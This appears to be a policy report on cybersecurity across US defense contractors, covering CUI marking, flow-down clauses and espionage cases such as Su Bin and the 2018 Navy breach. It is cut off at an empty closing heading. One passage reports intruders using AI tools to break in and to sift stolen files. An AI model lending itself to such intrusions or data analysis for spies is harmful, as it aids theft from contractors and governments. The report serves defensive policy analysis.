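# Securing the US defense industrial base's many contractors, and what the record shows for AI programs

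## How US defense work is spread across contractors

The US defense industrial base consists of the companies, universities and laboratories that do research, make products or provide services for the US military. Their customer is the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025 and commonly known as the Pentagon. Private companies do much of the design work on American weapons and most of the building, so they hold drawings, software, test results and plans that other governments want. Foreign intelligence services have repeatedly stolen such material, often from the smaller companies. In response, the Pentagon has added contract terms that require companies to protect this material and created a program to check that they do, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It suspended the program's outside audits in July 2026. An older and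 stricter system covers companies that handle classified work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a background paper for members of Congress, counts small and medium-sized businesses, university laboratories and multinational corporations as part of the defense industrial base. Their work ranges from building aircraft carriers to issuing laptops, but much of the money goes to a few large companies. In fiscal year 2023 Lockheed Martin received $61.4 billion in defense contracts, and the next four companies (RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) received about $83 billion combined. The primer also cites a Pentagon finding that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 after the early 1990s. That count covers only the largest companies. Tens of thousands of organizations are prime contractors in the ordinary sense, meaning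 that they have a contract directly with the government.

### How many companies there are

There is no exact count of the companies that do US defense work. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit for Congress, cites the Pentagon's estimate of over 200,000 suppliers. The rule that set up CMMC refers to more than 220,000 companies (Department of Defense, 2024). The Pentagon's amendment to its contracting rules, which put CMMC into contracts, gives a figure of 337,968 (Department of Defense, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2025).

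The last number is an estimate based partly on assumptions. Federal procurement data showed that an average of 32,756 organizations a year won Pentagon contracts, excluding the smallest purchases. Officials subtracted 4,592, their guess at how many sold only off-the-shelf goods, which left 28,164. They then assumed two bidders for every contract, which doubled the number to 56,328, and five subcontractors behind every bid, which multiplied that by six.

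Only the first of those figures is a count. The total includes losing bidders, because they must show compliance when they bid. It also assigns each subcontractor to a single bid, although many presumably supply several prime contractors. Without the losing bidders, the same arithmetic gives about 169,000. "Around 200,000" is probably as good a figure as anyone has. The total has to be estimated because, as the Department of Defense states in the same rule, it does not track subcontractors, since it has no contract with them.

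Most of these companies are small. The share is 68 percent in the 2025 rule and about 70 percent in Schwartz's (2026) testimony to the House of Representatives.

### The tiers, and why a prime cannot see down them

A subcontractor works for a prime contractor or for another subcontractor. GAO describes these companies in tiers, with prime contractors at the top, major subcontractors below them, and then the suppliers of parts, electronic components and raw materials. Jonathan Rue, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Invisible Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the average Pentagon supply chain has five or six tiers. He says the Pentagon cannot see past the second tier, and primes generally cannot see past their direct suppliers. He adds, quoting another article, that lower-tier companies tend to be "thinly capitalized"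 and to depend on a few contracts with narrow margins. Such companies have little to spend on computer security.

The F-35 fighter, which has roughly 40,000 parts, shows how hard it is to trace lower-tier suppliers. The Pentagon began mapping some of the aircraft's suppliers in 2020 and later extended the effort to all the parts, using government records and commercial data. GAO found that by April 2025 the Pentagon knew the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 parts. Officials estimated that they had the same information for less than 10 percent of the companies that supply the components and raw materials for those parts. The main federal procurement database leaves out the subcontracts that Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, signs with its suppliers. It listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 contracts, but the Pentagon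 learned from Lockheed Martin that some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets.

Suppliers have several reasons to withhold information. When the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts and supplies for the military, surveyed 63 suppliers, 22 declined or did not reply, and only five had given complete answers by the time of the GAO audit. Those that declined cited the lack of a contractual obligation, the extra work, a shortage of staff and money, and their unwillingness to share proprietary information. This information can be sensitive because a supplier that names its own sources shows the customer how to buy without it. One Pentagon official suggested that suppliers report directly to the government instead of through the prime contractor.

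Contractors that report a problem can also lose money. An official told the auditors that the magnets led to six-month production stoppages in 2023 and 2024, during which the Pentagon stopped paying the contractor.

Buying the information from a data company is only a partial substitute. In 2024 the Air Force assessed three commercial tools that map supply chains using shipping papers, company filings and press releases, and found the maps 60 to 70 percent accurate. Artillery ammunition is an exception. The Pentagon develops the designs and owns the rights to the data, so the Army knows far more about who makes it.

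GAO asked where goods come from. It is harder to find out how well a supplier guards its files, and a customer cannot check the network of a company it does not know exists. Even a prime contractor that knows a subcontractor's name cannot look up its security record, because the 2025 rule lets contractors see only their own entries in the government's database of compliance results. A subcontractor may choose to share a printout or screenshot of its entry.

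### Three kinds of information

A company's security requirements depend on the material it holds. US rules divide this material into three kinds, and the Department of War publishes the official definitions of the first two.

Federal contract information is information not meant for public release that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. It excludes information the government has made public and simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment.

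Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and for which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits special handling. It is more sensitive than ordinary contract paperwork, but it is not classified.

Classified information is material the government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because it judges that unauthorized release would damage national security. Only people and companies with a clearance may have it.

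All three can arise from one part. In a hypothetical example, the prime contractor orders an outer panel for a stealth aircraft from a company that molds composite materials. That company sends the molded panels to a machine shop for drilling and buys its resin from a chemical supplier's catalog.

- The order itself, with its quantities and delivery dates, is federal contract information.
- The drawing, with dimensions, layers and tolerances, is CUI, because export-control law and Pentagon policy restrict technical data with a military use.
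- Measurements of how much radar energy the finished panel reflects, and at which frequencies, would very likely be classified.

The molding company needs the order and the drawing. The machine shop needs only the part of the drawing that shows the holes, but that part is still CUI. The resin supplier may receive nothing sensitive. The radar measurements stay with the prime and its cleared staff, unless a subcontractor also has to test panels.

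Subcontractors further down the supply chain generally hold less sensitive material, but a company with a dozen employees can hold the same file as one with a hundred thousand. A company with only federal contract information must meet 15 basic security requirements, while one with controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet the 110 in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard.

The scheme is hard to apply to universities. The Department of Defense accepts that fundamental research, which scientists publish and share broadly, cannot be safeguarded as federal contract information or CUI. If a project's data later becomes CUI, however, the rules apply from that point. Commenters on the 2025 rule asked for examples of when a research project might become subject to the rules, but the department restated the principle and gave none.

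### Contract clauses and flow-down

The government places these duties on companies mostly through contracts. The Pentagon has its own standard clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and a contracting officer, who signs for the government, puts the relevant ones into each contract. The clauses bind both sides once they sign, and a company that violates one is in breach of contract.

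A contract binds only those who signed it, a principle lawyers call privity. In the example, the Pentagon has signed only with the prime. It has no contract to enforce against the molding company or the machine shop, and it may not know their names.

The government gets around this with flow-down. A clause in the prime's contract requires the prime to put the same duty into its subcontracts, along with the requirement to pass it on again. The prime therefore binds the molding company, and the molding company binds the machine shop. Each company answers to the customer directly above it. In principle, every company that holds the drawing has the same duty, including companies the government has never heard of.

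The 2025 rule also requires primes to withhold federal contract information and CUI from any subcontractor that has not indicated that it meets the required security level. Subcontractors must do the same with their own suppliers. Some commenters asked the Pentagon to extend the requirement no further than direct suppliers, and others asked it to protect primes from their subcontractors' failings. The Pentagon agreed to neither request. In its 2024 rule, it had already justified covering the whole chain on the grounds that the value of information "does not diminish when the information moves to contractors and subcontractors."

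That reasoning is sound, but flow-down leaves enforcement to customers who need the goods. For example, according to CNAS, every American maker of solid rocket motors depends on ammonium perchlorate, which had only one certified domestic source as recently as 2020. A second followed in 2021, but demand still exceeds supply. A motor maker would find it hard to drop a supplier over poor security, and would have some reason not to ask about security at all.

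### Who does what

Four government bodies recur in what follows.

- The Pentagon's chief information officer is responsible for CMMC. Kirsten Davies, who held the post in July 2026, signed the memorandum that suspended its second phase, as the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) reports.
- The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, employs the government's own assessors. They inspect contractors that handle the most sensitive unclassified work, and also the private companies authorized to assess everyone else. The Department of Defense has conceded that it lacks the staff to inspect the whole industrial base itself.
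- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises most of the companies cleared for classified work.
- The Justice Department can sue contractors that misstate their security, under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money by false statements. The law firm memo McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025) lists such allegations among the risks for contractors that do not comply.

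The Pentagon's program offices also set security requirements, although they are not security bodies. The office buying an aircraft decides which CMMC level the prime contractor must meet. Each company that subcontracts work then decides the level for the company it hires.

### The question for AI

If the US government paid for a large AI research effort and spread it over many companies, universities and laboratories, the contracts would look much like the panel's. The funding agency would sign with some of the organizations doing the research, which research agencies call performers. These would hire other organizations for computing, data, testing and software, and some of those would hire subcontractors of their own. Some of the work would be publishable, some would be unclassified but need protection, and some might be secret. The agency would have no contract with most of the organizations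 holding the material, and would have to rely on flow-down to reach them.

The Pentagon has tried for years to secure work that is spread across many contractors, and the long public record of that effort includes rules, audits, breaches and lawsuits. Does that experience give good reason to think that an AI program with the same structure could be secured?

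## What attackers took from contractors, and how they got in

Prosecutors and a Senate committee have published detailed findings on some thefts from US defense contractors. For many of the others, the details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, while the companies and the Pentagon confirmed little or disputed the story.

### The F-35 and other aircraft

Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2009 that spies had copied several terabytes of data about the design and electronics of the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, which was already making test flights. Six unnamed current and former officials told the reporters that intruders had broken into the program repeatedly. People briefed on the matter said the intruders got in through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. At least one breach appeared to have happened in Turkey and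 another allied country that was helping to develop the aircraft.

According to the same officials, the break-ins went back at least to 2007, and investigators were still finding traces of them in 2008. The intruders encrypted the data as they removed it, so nobody could tell exactly what they had taken. The plans for the flight controls and sensors seemed to be safe because they were stored on computers with no internet connection. Former officials blamed China, which denied it. In Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, Dorothy Denning of the Naval Postgraduate School cautioned that someone else could have hacked computers in China and attacked from there.

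Lockheed Martin told Reuters that it believed the *Journal* was wrong about successful attacks on the F-35, and its finance chief said the company knew of no breach of classified information, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*. The publication noted that the *Journal* and the finance chief could both be right, since a thief can take a great deal of sensitive material without accessing classified files. The Pentagon's inspector general had earlier reported that unauthorized access at BAE Systems, one of the main subcontractors, might have compromised technology for the fighter, but withdrew the report in October 2008 because the evidence was insufficient.

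The journalist Shane Harris later described the investigation in a book, part of which The World published as *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014). He dates the first raids to late 2006 and writes that the spies worked for months before anyone noticed. The Air Force knew that the data had not come from a military computer, but it did not know which company had lost it. The candidates were Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, BAE and more than a thousand other firms.

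When the Air Force's investigator went to a Lockheed office and asked for a laptop, company lawyers gave him a new one that had never been on the company's network. The generals in charge then demanded cooperation. Over the following months, investigators found that intruders had repeatedly entered the networks of Lockheed and of subcontractors in several countries. Harris names no sources for this account, so it deserves about as much trust as the *Journal*'s. The laptop story is at least plausible, because a contractor that opens its network to investigators may be helping them document its own failings.

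In May 2013 the *Washington Post* published a list of more than two dozen weapons systems whose designs intruders had compromised. The list came from a confidential report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon. The systems included the F-35 and F/A-18 fighters, the V-22 Osprey, the Black Hawk helicopter, the Littoral Combat Ship and three missile defense systems (the PAC-3 version of Patriot, THAAD and Aegis).

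The board did not accuse China or say when the thefts happened, how extensive each one was, or whether the data came from the government, a prime contractor or a subcontractor. *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns* (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013) cites a US official as saying that Chinese hackers obtained the information through the networks of private defense companies. A Lockheed official told the *Post* that the company was spending more time helping its partners and suppliers deal with attacks than on direct attacks against itself. The *Post* also reported that Chinese hackers turned to subcontractors after the Pentagon began sharing classified threat data with some defense companies in a pilot program.

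### The Su Bin case

The strongest evidence about these aircraft comes from a criminal prosecution. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to break into American companies' computers between October 2008 and March 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the plea, *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'*, named only one victim, Boeing, the prime contractor for the C-17 military transport.

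Prosecutors said little in that announcement about the weakness that let the hackers in, but they explained how the group chose what to steal. Su emailed his partners the names of people, companies and technologies to target. One of them broke in and sent back lists of the files and folders he could reach. Su marked the ones worth having, the hacker copied them, and Su translated some of them into Chinese. Su picked 146 files and folders from one 1,467-page list, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Prosecutors argued that without Su, the hacker would not have known whom to target or what to take.

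The filing describes some of the stolen files:

- Su translated a flight test plan for the F-35 and emailed it in May 2012. It set out how many aircraft Lockheed would build for testing, which components it would test and how. Skilled staff had put nearly 60,000 hours into it.
- In April 2010 his partner sent him photographs of a training presentation about the F-22's missile launcher. The launcher ejects missiles from inside the aircraft, which helps it stay hard to detect on radar.
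- The group also had seven C-17 technical manuals. The government estimated that these alone had cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million to write.

The total is less certain. Su's partner claimed to have taken 85,000 files on the C-17. Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War*, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop, puts the claim at 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes. Both claims come from the thieves, who had reason to impress their customers. When prosecutors unsealed the charges, Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) also reported 65 gigabytes, and no evidence that the C-17 data included classified information.

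Sciutto writes that the group had free access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion. The FBI investigated, Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014, and a federal judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July 2016.

Even with Su's emails, prosecutors could not always tell which company a file had come from. They explained in a footnote that many companies had worked on the projects jointly and that prime contractors had subcontracted parts of them. When a prime contractor and several suppliers have the same drawing on their networks, a stolen copy does not show whose network it came from.

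### What China did with the designs

Some of the stolen material reached people connected to the Chinese military. Su's partners were military officers, and the group addressed reports on what it stole to a department of the military's General Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Su also showed C-17 files to experts in China. In a report on a technology identified in the court papers only as "Project A", he wrote that the material would be vital in speeding up China's own development of the technology. But he was also trying to sell what he had, so his praise is weak evidence of the material's value.

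American officials have said that the thefts helped rivals develop their own systems. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a U.S. Senate hearing on the F-35 in June 2013 that he was reasonably confident about the protection of classified information on the aircraft but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information, some of which was "being stolen right now." Asked whether this made the F-35 more vulnerable, he said the larger effect was to reduce the money and time rivals needed for their own designs. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, said that information stolen from contractors had helped the Chinese develop systems, according to *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016).

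The Pentagon's spokesman, however, told Martinez and colleagues in May 2013 that it was incorrect to suggest that intrusions had eroded American capabilities or technological edge. His statement need not contradict Kendall's, which was about how quickly rivals could catch up.

None of these officials publicly matched a part of a Chinese aircraft to a stolen file. An unnamed military officer told the *Post* that China had saved 25 years of research, but gave no basis for the number. Kendall's claim is modest and fits the stolen files that prosecutors described. A flight test plan shows which tests an experienced manufacturer thought worth doing and how it organized them, though not how to build a fighter. Without the plan, a newcomer would have to work out the testing by trial and error.

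### A subcontractor four levels down

In July 2016 an intruder entered the network of an Australian aerospace engineering company with about 50 employees, whose name is not public. The company was four levels of subcontracting below the defense contracts it worked on, and one person handled all its IT. Mitchell Clarke, an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described the breach at a conference in October 2017.

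The intruder got in through a known flaw in the company's internet-facing helpdesk software, which had gone about a year without the available fix. Other internet-facing services still had default logins, with "admin" or "guest" as both the username and the password, which could also have let the intruder in. The company's computers also shared an administrator password, so control of one gave control of the others.

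The attackers took about 30 gigabytes of data from the network. The files, which were subject to US export controls, concerned the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. The Australian government described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified.

The company did not find the intruder. A partner organization alerted the Australian authorities in November, about four months after the break-in, and the authorities then helped clear the network. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defence industry, denied that the government was to blame for a small company's lax security. He had a point legally, since the government had no contract with a firm so far down the supply chain, but one of the firm's customers higher in the chain had sent it the files.

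### The Navy's undersea warfare data

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into the computers of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, the Navy's research organization for submarines and their weapons. Anonymous American officials gave this account to The Washington Post for *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, but they did not identify the company or describe the weakness the hackers used. The company may have been a prime contractor, since it worked for the center.

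They gave more detail about what was taken, which came to 614 gigabytes. It included material on Sea Dragon, a closely held project to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on submarines by 2020. The Pentagon had spent or requested more than $300 million for the project since late 2015. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about encryption systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit.

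A country can use some stolen data without building anything from it. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the *Post* that the last item, the library, could show China how much the United States knows about particular Chinese radars. Sensor data could likewise reveal how far away American forces can detect a Chinese submarine.

The Navy confirmed very little on the record. Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) and the *Post* both quote its spokesman, Commander Bill Speaks, who said that companies must notify the government of cyber incidents on networks that hold CUI but declined to discuss details. However, the Navy also asked the *Post* to withhold some facts about the missile, saying that publishing them could harm national security, which it would have had little reason to do if the story were false.

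All of the data sat on the contractor's unclassified network, yet the officials said it would count as classified once someone combined it. This is known as the aggregation problem. The officials did not say which pieces combined to reveal what, but in a hypothetical case, one file might give a missile's outer dimensions, another the weight of its fuel, a third the limits of the launch tube and a fourth the test schedule. Each might reasonably be unclassified, but an engineer with all four can estimate the missile's range and when it will enter service, which the Navy would want to keep secret.

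A company can therefore follow the marking on every file and still build up a collection that belongs on a classified network, and a thief who breaks in gets the whole collection at once. To notice the problem, someone has to see the whole collection and know which conclusions are secret. The contractor's IT staff may not know what is secret, and the Navy's program office doesn't routinely see what accumulates on a company's shared drive.

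The *Post* did not report who made the discovery or when. The Navy investigated with help from the FBI, and a Pentagon office assessed the damage. The secretary of the Navy then ordered a broader cybersecurity review, which appeared in March 2019. The reviewers concluded that contractors were still losing critical data and that the Pentagon and the Navy had a limited understanding of how much.

### The airlines and shipping companies

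The Senate Armed Services Committee had already documented that kind of ignorance at US Transportation Command, in the one case where somebody tried to count break-ins. The command moves American troops and equipment around the world and relies heavily on private companies. Airlines provide more than 90 percent of its capacity to carry passengers, and many of them promise aircraft for emergencies in return for preference in peacetime business. In 2013 the committee began to ask how much the command knew about break-ins at these companies, and in September 2014 it published the answer in *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*.

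The committee found about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the command's contractors in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by what security specialists call an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled and well-funded group that often works for a government. US agencies or the companies themselves attributed all 20 to China. The command knew of two. (The introduction to the report puts it at one, but the committee used two in its conclusions and in its announcement, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*.)

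According to the report, a phishing email (a message designed to trick the reader into giving an attacker access) probably led to malicious software on one airline's network. Chinese military hackers took emails, documents, passwords and source code from one contractor between 2008 and 2010. They also stole flight details and login credentials from an airline in the emergency program, and in 2012 they compromised several systems aboard a commercial ship carrying military cargo. The committee worried more about disruption than stolen designs, because an intruder already inside an airline's network could interfere with it when the military needed the aircraft.

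These companies' own contracts with the command required them to report intrusions, so the usual difficulty of monitoring subcontractors does not explain why the command knew so little. The reporting clause dated from 2010 and covered more than 80 companies, but by August 2013 they had filed only two reports under it. When the committee asked contractors how they read the clause, none read it as the command had intended. The clause applied only to networks that held Pentagon data at the time of the break-in, and companies did not always know which of their networks did.

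Other parts of the government often knew of intrusions but did not tell the command. The FBI and three military agencies had together learned of at least nine successful intrusions by these advanced groups, and the command had heard of one. The FBI frequently did not realize that a victim worked for the command. Military agencies that received the FBI's reports needed its permission to pass them on, and none asked. The command did not send the FBI a list of its contractors until January 30, 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over. The list had 80 names and did not mark the companies that mattered most in a war.

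The command then decided to require its contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Wider reporting duties for defense contractors followed.

### Intrusions since 2021

In October 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency issued a joint advisory about a long intrusion at an organization in the defense industrial base. The agencies did not name the organization or give its tier. They concluded that several hacking groups had probably been in its network, and that some had reached its email server as early as January 2021. CISA's response began about ten months later, in November 2021. The agencies never established how the intruders first got in. The intruders used a compromised administrator account to search mailboxes,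 copied contract-related files from shared drives, and later stole sensitive data with a custom tool.

The most recent cases involve AI. In November 2026, Google reported that an intruder had used an AI hacking tool during a break-in in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Google also found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyze stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Jones (2026) reported that a China-linked group had used such a tool against US defense and semiconductor companies (*China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*).

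The analysis of stolen information may matter most for small suppliers. Su Bin's partners needed someone who knew aviation, read English and had time to go through a 1,467-page list. The need for such labor limited how much a spy service could learn from a large, badly labeled collection of files. An AI system can read all of it in any language and look for the combinations of facts that made the Navy contractor's files so sensitive. Attackers may therefore now find it worthwhile to steal material that was once hardly worth sorting.

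### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who lost the data | Known weakness | What was taken | Time before discovery | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, about 2006–2008 | Two or three contractors, possibly more | Contractors' networks; no details | Several terabytes on design and electronics | Months | Unnamed officials; disputed by Lockheed Martin |
| Su Bin, 2008–2014 | Boeing and others; not always known | Not in the announcements | C-17, F-22 and F-35 files | Three years at Boeing, according to a book | Guilty plea and court filings |
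| Australian firm, 2016 | Subcontractor, four levels down | Unpatched software, default passwords | 30 GB on aircraft, bombs and ships | About four months | Named official |
| Navy contractor, 2018 | Company working for a Navy center | Not disclosed | 614 GB, including Sea Dragon | Not disclosed | Unnamed officials |
| Transport contractors, 2012–2013 | Companies under direct contract | Phishing in one case | Emails, passwords, flight details (2008–2013) | The command never learned of most | Senate inquiry |
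| Defense organization, 2021 | Not disclosed | Never established | Emails and contract files | About ten months | Joint agency advisory |

Late discovery is the best-supported pattern. Where the timing is known, intruders had access for months or years, and often an outsider noticed them first. A senior military official told the *Post* in 2013 that many companies "don't know they've been hacked until the FBI comes knocking". The Australian firm also learned of its breach from an outsider.

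It is less clear that the danger lies mainly at the bottom of the supply chain. The Australian company is the only victim here known to have been several tiers down. Boeing was a prime contractor, and the airlines and shippers dealt with the government directly. The Senate committee also cited a 2013 Bloomberg report that Chinese military hackers had reached almost every part of the US operations of QinetiQ, another defense contractor. The *Post*'s sources said that attackers shifted toward suppliers as the large companies improved. That makes sense, because attackers can steal a file from whichever company with a copy protects it least, but the evidence for the shift is a handful of remarks and one well-described breach.

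Simple mistakes, namely default passwords and missing updates, fully explain the Australian case. For most of the other cases, nobody has published how the intruders got in, so the public record doesn't show whether simple mistakes were to blame.

Almost everything in the table whose status is known was unclassified. Su claimed that the Project A papers were the most highly classified American material his group had seen, but as a salesman he had reason to exaggerate. Officials repeatedly said that the most secret plans stayed safe on isolated computers, and Kendall was also more confident about those plans than about unclassified material. The unclassified material was still enough to save rivals time and, in the Navy's case, to amount to something secret when combined. Only the Navy case shows this effect of combining files directly, though any company that works on one weapon for years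 is likely to collect files in the same way.

All of this evidence comes from breaches that somebody discovered and disclosed, which are unlikely to be typical. In the Senate inquiry, the committee asked 11 transport contractors about intrusions. Eight knew of none, and the other three reported 32 between them. The committee warned that the eight might have been victims without knowing it. The three may well have had the best security of the group, since a company has to watch its network closely to find an intruder. A count of known breaches can therefore make careful companies look less secure than careless ones. Breaches at small firms with one IT person are probably the most undercounted.

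Uneven disclosure also skews the record. Reporters pay more attention to thefts involving famous aircraft and secret missiles than to thefts from a shop that makes brackets. Companies seldom volunteer that they were breached, and intruders who cover their tracks well do not appear in the record. Nobody publishes the number of failed attacks. The known cases are good evidence of how thefts from contractors happen and what damage they can do, but they cannot show how common such thefts are or whether they became rarer after the Pentagon began to impose security rules.

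## Deciding what information is covered and passing the duty down the chain

The first steps in protecting unclassified weapons data are identifying the information that needs protection and writing the duty to protect it into every contract under which it is shared. Program managers, engineers and purchasing staff do most of this paperwork, and few of them are security specialists.

### Who decides that something is CUI

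The National Archives keeps a public registry of the categories of CUI. Whoever creates a document decides whether its contents fall into one of the categories, so thousands of people make this decision separately. With classified information, only designated officials may decide that something new is secret, and everyone else applies their decisions.

Controlled technical information is the most important category for weapons data. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard contract clause better known as 252.204-7012, defines it as technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on its access, use or release. Drawings, specifications, data sets and source code can qualify. The Pentagon puts a distribution statement, lettered A to F, on its technical documents. Statement A permits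 public release, and statements B to F restrict a document to particular readers, such as government agencies and their contractors. Information that would meet the criteria for any of statements B to F is controlled technical information.

A document that contains CUI should have "CUI" marked on every page. The first page should also have a box that names the responsible office, the category and the permitted readers. Even the government's security staff can get these details wrong. In DCSA's *SF-328 60 Day FRN Public Comments Requiring Response*, a company security officer with 30 years' experience pointed out that a draft government form had the box on page two.

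Clause 7012 applies to "covered defense information", which in practice means CUI connected with a Pentagon contract. It covers CUI that the government marks, or identifies in the contract, and gives to the contractor. It also covers CUI that the contractor collects, develops, receives, uses or stores while doing the work, whether or not it is marked. If an engineer at the molding company in the earlier example designs a tool from the dimensions of the stealth aircraft panel, no official ever sees the new drawing, so the company has to recognize it as CUI. The duty also applies to a file that arrives unmarked by mistake, though the company may not realize it.

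Universities can settle in advance whether the clause applies to some projects. The Department of Defense treats research as fundamental, and therefore outside the clause, if the contracting office has negotiated the scope with the contractor and the researchers, and if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the research is fundamental.

### Too many markings and too few

Pentagon offices apply these rules unevenly. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contracting offices did not always know which contracts required companies to hold CUI and lacked processes for marking documents and telling contractors when they were receiving CUI. In a second audit in 2023, the inspector general found that Pentagon organizations were not effectively checking whether documents and emails carried the required markings.

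Contractors made much the same complaint in 2026, when the Pentagon asked for comments on CMMC and received more than 1,100 responses. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes a post by the chief information officer's staff saying the feedback pointed to "inconsistent" marking by the department and resulting "operational friction."

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, published some of the most specific complaints in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a collection of unsigned responses from its members. One company described receiving material marked CUI that appeared to contain only publicly available company information, and files with no clear warning that an attachment contained CUI. Another member wrote that program managers frequently mislabel data and described "CUI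 creep", in which officials treat ordinary text or figures about off-the-shelf products as highly regulated. These companies want lighter rules and outsiders can't check their anecdotes, but the inspector general, who had no such interest, found similar failings.

Over-marking is expensive because clause 7012 applies to whole computer systems. Any unclassified system on which a contractor processes, stores or transmits covered information has to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. One marked attachment in an ordinary inbox can therefore bring a company's email server under those requirements. To limit the cost, companies can build an enclave, a separate part of the network for covered information, and do everything else on ordinary systems.

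The company that complained of surprise attachments said this arrangement fails because government contracting systems generally list one contact per company. Even if the company has separate email addresses for CUI and for other business, an official has no reliable way to find the right one. A respondent in commercial health care said an enclave might not work there at all, because potential CUI sits in the same clinical systems as other patients' records, and separating the two could disrupt the flow of data that care depends on.

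Officials probably mark too much partly because they bear none of these costs and may be blamed for a leak if they mark too little. Overmarking also weakens security, since employees who keep seeing the label on public information have reason to stop taking it seriously.

Without markings, employees have to recognize CUI from its contents. An aerospace engineer may manage that, but a purchasing clerk at a machine shop probably can't. The clerk may then send the file through an ordinary email account or store it with a cheap cloud service, and nobody will notice the mistake.

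Contractors recommended that the Pentagon require its program offices to mark sensitive information carefully, including by labeling each paragraph or section separately (portion marking). A supplier could then tell which two pages of a fifty-page specification are sensitive. Contractors also asked for standard guidance on common types of data. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Better marking was among the options, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the press coverage by the security company Hive Systems. The Pentagon had not adopted any of the options at that point.

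A change to the government-wide rules might help more. In June, *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) argued that contractors still did not know what they had to protect or who was responsible for identifying it. The following month, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described a proposed rule that addresses who is responsible. For each purchase likely to involve CUI, the agency would identify the information on a standard form that becomes part of the contract. The agency, which is best placed to decide what is covered, would have to do so before the work starts. The form would help lower-tier companies only if each customer passed on an accurate version.

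### When unclassified files add up to a secret

Marking every file correctly would not have solved the problem in the 2018 Navy breach, where officials said the stolen unclassified files would count as classified once combined. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. A compilation does not qualify by size alone, because even ten thousand drawings of brackets may reveal nothing more together than they do separately.

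The rule is workable for a report or a database, because an official can review the finished product and mark it. A contractor's network is harder to review because its contents change every day. Engineers add files from several contracts, backups and email archives preserve old ones, and the file that makes the collection sensitive may look as ordinary as the rest. A company may also supply two programs whose managers do not know about each other, in which case no official can see the whole collection.

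A program's classification guide lists which facts are secret, but a supplier that does only unclassified work may never have seen it. Companies also have little reason to search for a classified compilation, because a company that found one would have secret information on an unclassified network and could expect an investigation and a costly cleanup.

Clause 7012 helps only slightly. It covers unclassified systems and leaves the rules for classified work unchanged. It defines adequate security as protection proportionate to the consequences and probability of loss, and it requires a contractor to go beyond the standard when the contractor "reasonably determines" that extra measures may be necessary. A large and revealing collection of files would seem to qualify, but the contractor has to make that judgment and may not know what its files reveal. Deleting old files and keeping programs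 on separate systems would probably help more, since neither requires that knowledge.

### How clause 7012 developed

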